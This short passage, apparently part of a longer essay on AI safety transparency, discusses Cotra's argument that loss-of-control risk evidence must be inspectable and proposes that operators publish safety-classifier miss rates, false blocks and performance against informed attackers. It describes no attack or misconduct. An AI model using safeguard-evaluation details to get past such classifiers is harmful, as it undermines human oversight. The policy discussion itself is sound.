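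A reviewer's assurance is still weaker evidence than the examples themselves. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgments that outsiders can't inspect. In Cotra's view, the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for reviewers to simply verify what companies claim. Companies seldom make precise claims, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure the risk.

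Safety classifiers are in a somewhat better position because some of their important properties are easy to measure. An operator could publish how often a classifier misses harmful inputs, how often it blocks harmless ones, and how it performs against an attacker who knows the design. An outside reviewer could check those figures against the full set of examples. Bosco and Srinivasan did part of this by reporting harmful answers only as overall rates. Such figures would let customers and regulators compare safeguards without revealing which inputs get through.
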